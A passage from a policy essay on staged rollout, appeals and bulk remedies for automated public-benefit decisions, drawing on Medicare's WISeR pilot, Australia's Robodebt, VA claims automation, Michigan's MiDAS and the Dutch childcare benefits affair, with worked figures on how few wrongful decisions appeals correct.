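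The effect faded between the first quarter and the second, so an evaluation after three months would have overstated it. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* makes clear that the study also can't show whether patients needed the care they went without. Savings are therefore a bad basis for deciding to expand, since refusing a necessary treatment saves as much as refusing a useless one. CMS would need clinicians with no stake in the payments to review a random sample of refusals, and someone to find out what happened to those patients.

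### Robodebt's quick expansion

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with tax records and demanded money back where they differed. At first, staff reviewed the cases by hand. An automated version began with a limited release in July 2016, and the department moved to full scale that September. By the end of the year, the department was starting about 20,000 cases a week, roughly as many as the manual process had handled in a year.

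Two months of limited use could show that letters went out, the website worked and the system produced debts, but not whether people owed the money. The system often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and compared the average with what she had reported each fortnight. Someone who had earned nothing for six months while on benefits, and a good wage for the other six, could appear to have hidden her earnings. If she didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, the system used the average to calculate a debt, and a trial judged by the number of debts raised would have counted that as a success.

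Establishing the fault took far longer than the trial itself. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) cites the Federal Court order of November 2019 that found such debts had no legal basis. The order came more than three years after the limited release. The scheme eventually raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people.

An agency can't make each stage last three years, but the department could have found this fault without a court. Carney notes that government departments already held data contradicting the assumption that recipients had steady incomes. In a silent run on closed cases with known fortnightly earnings, the department could have compared the averages with the real figures before anyone received a letter. A staged introduction would also have required a legal opinion on averaging before the first stage, because accuracy can't justify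 a method that the law doesn't allow.

In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that the department evaluate the system thoroughly before extending it, and extend it only in increments. The advice was sound for a new system, but the department was already running this one at full scale.

### How a pilot becomes permanent

A public agency can keep a pilot going for years without anyone deciding to make it permanent. The team that ran the old process moves to other work, and managers count the expected savings in next year's budget. The supplier's contract comes up for renewal before the evaluation is ready, so the agency extends it for another year to avoid an interruption. Each step is reasonable by itself, but after a few, ending the pilot would require money and staff that the agency no longer has.

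WISeR shows how a legislature can contribute to this. In June 2026 a House committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off the trial's funding, and in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the trial. The spending bill stalled, and the trial continued under a temporary measure that Congress passed, in force until 11 December. Legislators were also short of evidence. In a June letter released by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), House members complained that CMS had not published comprehensive data on how the trial was going.

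The trial also began without a decision by Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the notice creating WISeR to Congress before it took effect.

A pilot can also expand while still being called a pilot. CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services in later years. A planning document from June 2025 that EFF obtained lists candidates such as cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, some of which would need urgent approval. Evidence from back injections would be of little use in judging these services, because a patient can usually survive a month's delay to an injection. Each new service should start with a silent run and a small first stage.

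The agency can keep the system from becoming permanent by default by putting a sunset clause at the end of each stage. The system would continue only if a named official signed a short published statement giving the measured error rate, the harm found so far and the result of the last practice run of the old process. If nobody signs, the cases go back to the caseworkers. The agency also has to set aside money for that return at the beginning, because a project team short of funds will spend it on the next stage.

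## Giving each person a way to have a decision reversed

Even a careful rollout leaves some people with a wrong decision. The agency usually doesn't know who they are, so it relies on them to object, and many won't.

### What a claimant needs

Suppose the benefits agency wrongly stops a claimant's payment. To get it back, she has to know about the decision and the reasons for it, and reach a reviewer with the power and time to change it. The reviewer has to answer before she loses something money can't replace. The agency then has to restore her payments and correct whatever it told other bodies about her.

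The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays benefits to veterans made ill or injured by their service and to their survivors, has had trouble with several of these steps. When a family claims for a veteran's funeral costs, software can read the forms, decide the claim and write the letter. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates Led to Some Burial Transportation Benefits Being Incorrectly Processed* (2025) estimated, from a sample of 150, that in about 4,700 of 12,500 such claims the letter gave no decision on the cost of transporting the body. Because the department hadn't made that decision, the families could hardly appeal it.

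Federal law requires the department's letters to summarise the evidence, explain which requirements a refused claimant didn't meet, and tell her how to see the evidence. They must also list any findings in her favour. These findings bind later decision-makers unless clearly wrong, so she doesn't have to prove the same facts again on appeal. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found that nearly all of about 8,100 automated grants to survivors had a legal or procedural fault in the decision or the letter. The faults included missing favourable findings and incomplete summaries of the evidence. Most of these survivors were entitled to the money, so the immediate harm was small, but the same omissions in a refusal would make it harder to challenge.

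The reasons given for a decision don't help a person contest it if they concern someone else's case. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026) describes Paul Rushing, an Army veteran who had a stroke at 54. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) refused his claim in a letter that cited medical problems unrelated to his. In July he submitted a note from a VA doctor, and within days the department refused him again. According to documents that NOTUS reviewed, the adjudicator had not assessed the new evidence.

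A reviewer who looks only at the point the claimant raised can miss a lot. In the Netherlands, as De Bellis explains, a taxpayer must ask the tax authority to review a decision before going to court, and the authority then considers the whole case afresh on the current facts. This can reveal a mistake the taxpayer didn't know about. Lawyers at the VA's appeals board have had less time for such reviews since the department raised their quotas. In a survey for their union, 93% said they could no longer review an appeal completely afresh. The union has an interest in that result, but one board lawyer also told NOTUS that colleagues send a case back after finding the first mistake and leave any others for someone else.

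### The rights as they stand

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision rests on a contract or on the person's consent, Article 22(3) gives her the right to contest it, give her own view and have a human intervene. Public bodies normally rely instead on a law that authorises the automated decision. That law must include "suitable measures" to protect people, but it doesn't have to grant the same three rights, so a benefits claimant has to look for her rights in national legislation.

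If a caseworker makes the final decision, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud flag that caseworkers almost always follow might count as one.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, but it doesn't entitle claimants to ask for this. Article 86 gives them a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an official made the decision. It doesn't give them a right to have the decision reviewed.

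De Bellis concludes that Article 86 wouldn't help a taxpayer whom an AI system had flagged for fraud, because the act's list of high-risk uses leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud. But that exception is in the entry on credit scoring, and the separate entry on public benefits doesn't include it, so a benefits claimant probably has a better case. It is also uncertain when claimants could start using Article 86. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay to December 2027 covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, which contain Article 14 and the rules on which systems are high-risk. Article 86 is in a later chapter, but a claimant probably couldn't use it until those rules apply.

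In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a general prohibition with exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. An organisation that makes a significant automated decision about someone must tell her about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These safeguards apply only to decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". They took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't cover earlier decisions, so the families whose child benefit HMRC suspended in 2025 can't use them. HMRC also says its staff made those decisions. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* adds that new rules on handling data protection complaints began in June 2026, but a complaint about how an agency used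 someone's data doesn't settle whether she qualifies for a benefit.

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to American federal agencies. It requires them to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", if AI is the principal basis for a decision with significant effects. An agency's chief AI officer can waive this requirement. A 2024 memorandum had also required agencies to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, but the 2025 one dropped this. People who don't know that a system misread their file may not see a reason to appeal.

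None of these four sets of rules requires an agency to put the person back where she was once she wins.

### The share of mistakes that appeals correct

A right to appeal only corrects a mistake if the person uses it and wins, so

share of wrongful decisions corrected = share that people appeal × share of those appeals that succeed.

Suppose the agency stops all 10,000 payments, 3,000 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly stopped claimants appeal and 80% of them win, the agency corrects 240 of the wrong decisions, or 8%, and 2,760 eligible people stay without their benefit. Perfect reviewers would raise the share corrected to only 10%, but persuading twice as many people to appeal would raise it to 16%. This agency should therefore write clearer letters and call claimants before it spends money on better reviewers.

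Even 8% overstates how much harm the appeals prevent. If half of the 240 get their money only after losing their homes or taking out expensive loans, appeals have spared just 4% of the claimants whose payments were wrongly stopped from lasting harm.

The agency can't calculate the 8% from its appeal records. Suppose 2% of the claimants whose payments it rightly stopped also appeal, and all of them lose.

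| | Wrongly stopped | Rightly stopped | What the agency sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments stopped | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 300 | 140 | 440 |
| Successful appeals | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Decisions nobody appealed | 2,700 | 6,860 | 9,560 |

The agency knows only that claimants appealed 4.4% of its decisions and that 55% of those appeals succeeded, so it reversed 2.4% of its decisions. A manager could easily report 2.4% as the error rate, when the actual rate is 30%. A pilot with 60 errors in 200 cases would produce about five successful appeals and the same apparent error rate of 2.4%, well below the level that triggers the agency's stop rule.

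### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Private insurers provide Medicare coverage to about 33 million people through Medicare Advantage, and they require advance approval for many treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the American health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of those they reconsidered. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the published figures don't show which denials it influenced.

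Multiplying the two percentages shows that appeals overturned about 9.3% of all denials, or about 380,000. This figure is comparable to the benefits agency's 2.4%, not its 8%, because nobody knows how many of the 4.1 million denials were wrong. If the unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, appeals corrected 11.5% of all wrongful denials. If 40% of the unappealed denials were wrong, that share was about 21%, and if 8% were wrong, it was about 57%.

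The people who appeal are not a random sample. They may have stronger cases or more serious illnesses than other patients, or a doctor with staff to do the paperwork. KFF also points out that some first requests may have lacked documents, in which case the insurer's denial may have been reasonable.

The trend suggests that many good cases still go unappealed. In 2019 people appealed 7.5% of denials. That share has since grown, yet the success rate has stayed above 80%. If people had appealed only the strongest cases in 2019, the success rate should have fallen as they began to appeal weaker ones. This evidence is modest because the mix of treatments and denials may also have changed.

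In 2025, six large Medicare Advantage insurers overturned an average of 67% of the denials that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). This figure covers only non-urgent requests, so it doesn't show that the success rate fell from 80.7%. It also can't be converted into a share of all denials, because new federal rules require insurers to publish the percentage of appeals that succeed but not the number of appeals. An insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

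A high success rate on appeal also does little to help patients who can't wait. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that insurers deny requests for care after a hospital stay at substantially higher rates than requests for care in general. If a patient needs a place in a nursing facility this week, winning an appeal next month may be of little use.

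### Automation errors in veterans' claims

VA employees said that an automated tool for speeding up claims reviews makes mistakes that can delay benefits or lead to a refusal (Hogan, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, November 2026).

The department's main tool of this kind is Automated Decision Support, which searches a veteran's file and federal records and writes a summary for the employee who decides the claim. In 2023 the department's inspector general found that the tool had missed relevant information and "identified false evidence". A former employee told The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, that the tool was "really hit or miss" and that he often had to find what it had missed.

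The department had answered similar criticism earlier in the year. It told The War Horse that it had improved the tool since 2023 and that the inspector general had accepted its progress. At a House hearing that FedScoop covered in July, a department official said that a trained employee decides every disability claim. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because an employee who reads only the summary will decide without seeing the page that the tool missed, and the decision will still legally count as a human one.

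The department also says accuracy is rising. Its figures in May showed that it had handled 94% of individual medical issues correctly, against a target of 98%, and 84% of whole claims. An official put the appeal rate at about 11%. If that is a share of all decided claims, at least five in every 16 claims with an error went unappealed, even if nobody appealed a correct decision. Some of those errors will have been harmless or in the veteran's favour.

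The department refused 35% of claims in the 2024 fiscal year and 39% in late 2025, according to NOTUS, and the number of pending requests for a second review has doubled since January 2025. Automation may not be the main cause, because the department also imposed overtime and strict production targets and lost 2,400 claims processors. Veterans have also benefited from faster decisions, with the average wait falling from about five months to under three.

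Appealing can take persistence. John Cordle, a retired Navy officer, filed a claim in 2022 and received three refusals before the appeals board raised his benefit by $1,400 a month. AI can make the process easier. Another veteran, who is about 80, had ChatGPT draft a further claim and received $2,000 more a month about six weeks later. But he is a former software developer, and the veterans who most need this help may be the least likely to use it.

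### What an auditor can ask for

An auditor who wants to know whether reversal works should ask for random rechecks of decisions nobody appealed. In the benefits agency's case, 2,700 of the 9,560 unappealed decisions are wrong. Rechecking 400 at random would cost 20,000 and find about 113 errors. The auditor could then estimate that between 24% and 33% of the unappealed decisions are wrong, and that appeals correct roughly 7% to 9% of all wrongful decisions. She should also recheck some failed appeals, because 60 of the 200 claimants who lost their appeals were eligible.

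She also needs to know who rechecks decisions and what they look for. Each month a VA specialist rechecks three to five randomly chosen claims from each employee. An official in the inspector general's office told NOTUS that her team finds more errors than the department does because the department's checklist is limited. The department had a separate, weaker checklist for automated death benefits. It mainly covered whether the software had read the data correctly and followed its own rules, so a reviewer could pass a claim even if a rule was legally wrong.

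An independent sample can be small. The inspector general's team used 150 burial claims to estimate that 83% of the 12,500 contained an error and that 16% had led to underpayments, totaling about $1.9 million. An agency can also find and correct errors without waiting for each family to appeal, as the department had already done with about 4,000 premature refusals of transport costs.

The auditor should also ask how long restoration takes, counted from the day the person first went without money to the day she had all of it back. If the agency counts from her appeal, it leaves out the weeks she spent gathering evidence. VA employees told NOTUS that an appeal resets the clock on a refused claim, so the official backlog shrinks while the veteran is still waiting. The agency should report the slowest tenth of cases as well as the median, and include cases that are still open. Medicare Advantage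 insurers had a median response time of about one day for non-urgent requests in 2025, but they don't have to publish the range, so the public can't tell how long the slowest responses took.

Copies of a wrong decision can be hard to trace. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects someone's data must tell everyone it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Article 19 doesn't require the recipients to reconsider what they did with the old data, such as refusing a tenancy. An auditor could pick 50 reversed decisions, obtain the list of recipients for each, and check whether the recipients' records now match the agency's. If the agency can't produce the lists, it can't know whether other organisations still hold the wrong decisions.

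### Reviewing every adverse decision

Instead of relying on appeals, the agency could have a caseworker review every decision to stop a payment. At 50 each, 10,000 reviews would cost 500,000. If the reviewers made no mistakes, they would find the 2,760 wrongful decisions that appeals leave uncorrected, at a cost of about 181 each.

Whether reviewing every case is worthwhile depends mostly on how much harm a review can still prevent. If a review can prevent 3,000 of lasting harm per wrongful decision, it pays for itself when more than about 1.7% of decisions are wrong. If the claimant has already gone without money for two months and only 500 of harm is still preventable, the threshold rises to 10%. An agency that intends to review every case should therefore do so before the payments stop.

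Reviewers under pressure may agree with the system by default. A lawyer who represents veterans told NOTUS that staff with high targets have a reason to click "approve" when the AI has already done so. If the agency's reviewers caught only 65% of the wrongful decisions, 1,050 eligible people would still lose their payments. They might also be less willing to appeal if the agency had told them it had already checked the decision.

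The VA's system for death benefits can grant a claim by itself, but it passes any claim it can't grant to an employee. This saves money by reserving staff time for the cases where someone might lose out. It doesn't prevent mistakes in the claimant's favour. The VA Office of Inspector General estimated that at least 2% of the automated grants led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million over a year. Nobody appeals a mistaken grant, so the department can find these errors only by rechecking.

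In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Insurers in Medicaid managed care, a program for people on low incomes, don't face this automatic check, and they overturned 47% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. According to KFF, federal inspectors have suggested that the prospect of independent review may make insurers examine appeals more carefully, although the two programs differ in other ways. For the benefits agency, sending all 200 failed appeals to an independent reviewer at the same price would cost 10,000 and correct up to 60 more decisions, but it wouldn't help the 2,700 eligible people who never appealed.

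Reviewing every decision at a national scale takes a lot of skilled labour. Patients left about 3.6 million Medicare Advantage denials unappealed in 2024. If a clinician spent 15 minutes reviewing each one, the work would take around 900,000 hours, or about 500 clinicians working full time for a year.

A public body can limit the cost by matching the level of review to the harm a mistake could do. It could have a caseworker review every decision that might leave someone unable to pay for housing or food, and recheck a random sample of the others. If the error rate for a group of decisions in the sample is above the break-even rate, the body would review that whole group. A mistaken request for a document might cost a claimant 20 in time and fees, so a check costing 50 would never be worth it, and a telephone number that someone answers would be enough.

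## Correcting wrongful decisions in bulk

Appeals correct wrongful decisions one at a time. If a single faulty rule has produced thousands of them, a court, a legislature or the agency itself can try to undo them together. Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands have each tried this after a scandal over automated benefit decisions. In all three places, the last compensation came, or is due, more than ten years after the first errors.

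### What courts and legislatures can undo

Suppose the benefits agency stops all 10,000 payments, and six months later a court finds the procedure unlawful because the agency had not heard from the claimants first. If the court annuls the decisions retroactively, the agency owes 30 million in missed payments. Of that, 9 million would go to the 3,000 eligible people and 21 million to the other 7,000, who would have lost the benefit under a lawful procedure.

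Partly to avoid such disruption, some legal systems allow milder orders. In England and Wales, the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 lets a court delay an annulment until a set date, or remove or limit its effect on the past. Once a delayed annulment takes effect, it can still undo the decision from the date it was made. The court must consider the interests of people who would gain from an annulment, the interests of those who relied on the decision, and anything the authority has offered to do, and it can attach conditions. An order limited to the future would give the 3,000 eligible people nothing for the past six months unless the court made repayment a condition. A three-month delay would suit this case better, provided the agency used the time to check all 10,000 files and repay everyone who was eligible.

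American federal courts can send a rule back to an agency for correction without cancelling it, which lawyers call remand without vacatur. The usual test comes from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a 1993 case about fees that the commission charged the companies it regulated. The court weighed the seriousness of the fault against the disruption from cancelling the rule. It left the rule in force, partly because the commission would otherwise have had to refund the fees and might not have been able to charge them again under a corrected rule. Companies can usually manage without a refund for a year or two, but if a court left a faulty benefits rule in force, claimants would go on losing income while the agency improved its reasons.

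| Remedy | What it restores | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Annulment from the start | The legal position, as if the agency had never decided | The practical consequences, and sometimes a separate fight over repayment |
| Delayed annulment | The same, but later | Losses that grow during the delay |
| Annulment for the future only | Nothing already lost, though it prevents new harm | Every past decision |
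| Remand without vacatur | Nothing until the agency reconsiders | The rule, which stays in force meanwhile |
| Restitution | Money the authority took or withheld | Fees, loans and evictions that followed |
| Damages | The value of losses that people can prove | Losses that nobody can prove or price |
| Special compensation law | Whatever the legislature chooses, even for people who could not have sued | Losses outside the scheme's categories |

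A class action lets a few people pursue restitution or damages for everyone in the same position. It may have to go to a different court from an ordinary appeal. *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026) explains that a Dutch citizen challenges an automated decision about her in an administrative court, but a class action against the automated process belongs in a civil court. Campaigners sued in civil court over SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, and in 2020 won a judgment that ended the system but awarded no compensation.

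Legislatures can also annul decisions in bulk. In 2024 the UK Parliament quashed the convictions of hundreds of people who had run post offices, without requiring them to appeal. Faulty accounting software had made it look as if they had stolen money.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud. The software looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. It sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the quarter, including weeks she had not worked. It then sent her multiple-choice questions, often through an online account she no longer used, and recorded a finding of fraud if she didn't answer within about ten days. The state could demand that she repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount.

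Fixed rules produced these findings without any statistical score. Much of the harm came from managers' policy choices to let the software decide without a caseworker and to treat a failure to respond as evidence of fraud.

The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, after claimants sued. An early review of 22,427 automated findings showed that 93% were wrong. By August 2017, nearly four years after the launch, the agency had reviewed 62,784 fraud findings. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the software had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that involved staff. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, but a 44% error rate suggests that staff were working under much the same bad policy. The agency found these cases in its own records, so people didn't have to come forward. It refunded about $21 million.

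Claimants sought damages in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, accusing the state of seizing pay, tax refunds and other assets without due process, Legal News reported. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court sharply reduced the group by limiting the case to people from whom the state had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before the suit began, according to MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*. In 2022 the same court confirmed that claimants could sue the state for damages, and the parties settled for $20 million. The Court of Claims gave its final approval in January 2024, and the State of Michigan promised payments within the next few months in *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

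The judge called the result "a 100 percent settlement or better" for the people the lawyers could represent. The claimants' lawyers told Bridge Michigan (*Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*) that people who had been through a traumatic life event would get substantially more. But MIRS News reported that only 8,205 people were eligible, of whom 3,206 filed claims. The agency had at first estimated that the system affected more than 40,000 people, so at most about 8% of those affected received damages, averaging some $6,200 before legal fees. The others could get a refund but no compensation for a bankruptcy or a lost home.

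### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt, which went to full scale after a two-month limited release, also relied on a fixed rule, which averaged a person's income across fortnights. When the average didn't match what the person had reported, the department asked them to explain the difference. If they couldn't, the department decided they owed a debt, although under ordinary legal principles it should have had to prove the debt.

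An averaging rule, not a statistical model, calculated the debts, and officials had good reason to doubt it from the beginning. Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest settlement, quotes a royal commission's account of how the rule was adopted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. In 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and said, falsely, that the method of assessing income would not change.

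The government did not admit that it had no proper legal basis until November 2019, five years after that warning. It could have stopped much sooner, because the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. A government appeal to the second level would have produced a public ruling, but the department did not appeal. It repaid or reconsidered the individual debt and kept using the method against everyone else. Carney (2023) writes in *The Automated Welfare State* that the government "gamed" this form of review, and that tribunals corrected only 0.05% of robodebts.

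According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney's later count of 526,000 people is higher, probably because it includes debts that didn't depend on averaging. The government could use its own records to trace those who had paid.

The government agreed to the first settlement in November 2020. The Conversation describes it as repayment of the A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest. A court approved it in 2021, and people received their shares of the A$112 million in 2022, averaging less than A$300 each. Then the royal commission published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Some suggested that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared. Two claimants appealed against the first settlement, and in September 2025 the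 government agreed to pay up to A$475 million more in compensation. Beach approved this second settlement in June 2026.

The second settlement required people to register. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) stated that anyone who missed the 6 March 2026 deadline would lose their entitlement, but the court later admitted people who registered by mid-May. About 125,000 claimants registered, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Even if all of them had unlawful debts, they would make up only 29% of the 433,000.

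Services Australia expects fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments to begin in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*, updated October 2026). In June 2026 the court heard that all the individual payments would be complete by the end of July 2028, so the timetable may already be slipping.

The settlement also recognises that the debts contributed to some people's deaths. It created a new category for people who developed a psychiatric illness as a result of the death of someone close to them. Beach wrote of the wider suffering that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate".

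### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and works out the exact amount after the end of the year. Some repayments are inevitable because parents' incomes change. *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal* (Blokker, 2026) describes how an all-or-nothing approach turned these ordinary corrections into a disaster. Officials made parents suspected of fraud repay the whole year's benefit, so a clerical error could lead to a debt of tens of thousands of euros. Intense media coverage of a fraud case in 2013 helped to make the policy this rigid.

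Earlier in the process, a machine-learning model's scores helped select parents for audit, using indicators that included a foreign background. This model was separate from SyRI, although Blokker treats it as part of that system. It made some families much more likely to be audited, but human policy determined the size of the debts, so a fairer model would have distributed the debts differently without reducing them.

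The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of parents in 2017. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach for years and changed its position only in 2019. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

The government asked parents to come forward by the end of 2023. According to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), 69,577 had applied by the end of 2025, and the recovery organisation had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. It had tried to speed things up with a short first test, followed by a full assessment. About 14,740 parents, a third of everyone recognised, did not qualify at the first test but did at the full assessment.

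Missing evidence made these assessments harder. In some cases the authority could no longer show that it had written to a parent before cancelling her benefit, which could count in her favour. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that, according to NRC's sources, officials had ignored internal warnings and the error had delayed help for real victims. The responsible minister replied in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) that the report was incorrect and incomplete. Postal records show that a standard letter was sent, but not whether or how the parent answered. The minister refused to reassess everyone because that would cause great anxiety and further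 delay. The number of recognised parents who were victims therefore remains uncertain.

The average basic award was about €40,400. The government's answers to parliamentary questions, published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), put the budget for the whole operation at €11.3 billion, and NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported that it was heading towards €12 billion. The basic awards had cost just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to a copy of the same answers on berthub.eu. The rest of the budget covers further damages, parents' other debts, help from municipalities, schemes for relatives, and the cost of running the operation.

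Parents who lost more than the basic award covers can claim extra damages, and these claims are now the main backlog. More than 20,000 parents had claimed by June 2026, and the ministry expects about 26,000 in total. The committee handling the claims would have needed at least another ten to twenty years, so the ministry moved them to two faster routes, the online service MijnHerstel and SGH, a foundation that hears each parent's story. SGH was finishing about 300 claims a month in September and needs to reach 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). At 300 a month, the 7,250 claims it had in July would take two years, but the government wants to finish by the end of 2027. About 8,700 objections to earlier decisions were also open at the end of 2025.

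Dutch law normally discourages such delays by making a late authority pay a daily penalty. In June 2026 the highest administrative court concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive in the recovery operation. An authority with too few assessors can't decide faster, even when delays cost it money.

Payments could not repair some of the harm. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,100 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed outside the home between 2015 and 2020, although the count doesn't show that the debts caused the placements. A special team supports about 1,700 parents who now live abroad. A few want to return, but they have to find their own housing. According to the parliamentary questions in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a court in The Hague held the state liable in November 2026 for harm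 to the children of one affected parent. Those children may get damages, but they have already grown up in a household deep in debt.

### What to prepare before launch

For every decision, an agency should store the data as it stood that day, the version of the rule or model, the result, the letters sent and any reply. If version 2.3 later turns out to have misread travel dates, staff can list every case it affected and run the corrected version on the same data. This works only if the agency has the right data. Robodebt's records held annual income, so nobody could calculate the correct debts from them. In such cases, an agency should cancel the debts, because people can't be expected to find payslips from years ago.

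An agency should trace everyone affected, including people who never received a formal decision against them. Robodebt's second settlement pays nothing to people who answered the department's letter and received a debt calculated from their own figures, even though some found the process distressing. The Dutch operation had to add separate schemes for children, former partners, bereaved relatives and people with wrongful decisions about other benefits. Listing such groups at the start could save an agency years.

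An agency should correct wrongful decisions without waiting for people to claim. Only 39% of eligible people claimed in Michigan, and at most 29% of people with unlawful debts registered in Australia. One Australian objector pointed out that many of the people with these debts were vulnerable and hadn't needed to register for the first settlement. The Australian government also gets back any leftover compensation, so it gains when people don't register. An agency knows how much it took from each person and often has their bank details, so it can refund that money automatically. It should ask for a claim only where it needs facts it doesn't have, such as whether someone was evicted.

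Agencies should pause recovery of disputed debts. Michigan's unemployment agency was sued again after MiDAS, this time for collecting overpayments while people's appeals were pending. The $55 million settlement covers money taken between March 2020 and April 2024 (FOX 2 Detroit, *Michigan unemployment agency will pay $55M to workers under class-action settlement*). It is nearly three times the size of the MiDAS settlement, and the agency admitted no wrongdoing. Bankruptcy, eviction and repossession are among the harms that qualify for a larger payment (Top Class Actions, *$55M Michigan unemployment insurance class action settlement*). A pause costs an agency much less than such a settlement, since it can still collect most valid debts once the dispute is over.

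If a tribunal rejects the method behind one debt, the agency should extend the pause on collection to all debts that depend on that method until it has appealed or changed the method. Under this rule, Robodebt would have stopped soon after its first tribunal defeats.

A pause on the agency's own collection may not be enough. Dutch law also protected recognised parents from private creditors for a year, but it couldn't bind creditors in other countries. The Dutch government reached an agreement with Belgium, where about half of the parents abroad live.

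**Reserve funds.** SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022) reported that the Bauserman settlement depended on Michigan's legislature approving the money. The benefits agency could avoid this by setting aside money whenever it stops a payment without checking the flag first. If 30% of its flags are wrong and each wrongful stop does 3,000 of lasting harm, it should reserve 900 per stop, or 180,000 for the first 200. The project's budget would then show the harm alongside the savings. As the Dutch backlog shows, the agency also needs a plan for finding assessors.

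Lawmakers may also have to prevent compensation from reducing recipients' benefits. Australia's government promised that Robodebt compensation would not count as income for people on benefits (Department of Social Services, *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*). But Services Australia still asks recipients to report changes in their savings, which could affect their benefits. Dutch parents abroad can lose local benefits after receiving compensation, and the ministry considers it unrealistic to negotiate exemptions with every country.

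### Flat payments and individual assessment

A flat payment is quick because nobody has to measure each person's loss, but for the same reason it is often the wrong amount. Suppose 2,700 of the agency's 3,000 wrongly stopped claimants each suffered 1,000 of lasting harm, and the 300 who couldn't pay their rent each suffered 21,000, for an average of 3,000. Suppose also that assessing a claim costs 500 and that staff can finish 100 a month. The assumed cost per claim is close to Australia's, where administration may use up to A$60 million for about 125,000 claimants, or A$480 each.

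| Scheme | Time to finish | Cost of assessment | Paid beyond people's losses | Losses not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 to everyone | Weeks | 0 | 5.4 million | 5.4 million |
| Assess everyone | 30 months | 1.5 million | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 to everyone, and assess the 900 who ask for more | Weeks for most, nine months for the rest | 450,000 | 0 | 0, if all 300 are among the 900 |

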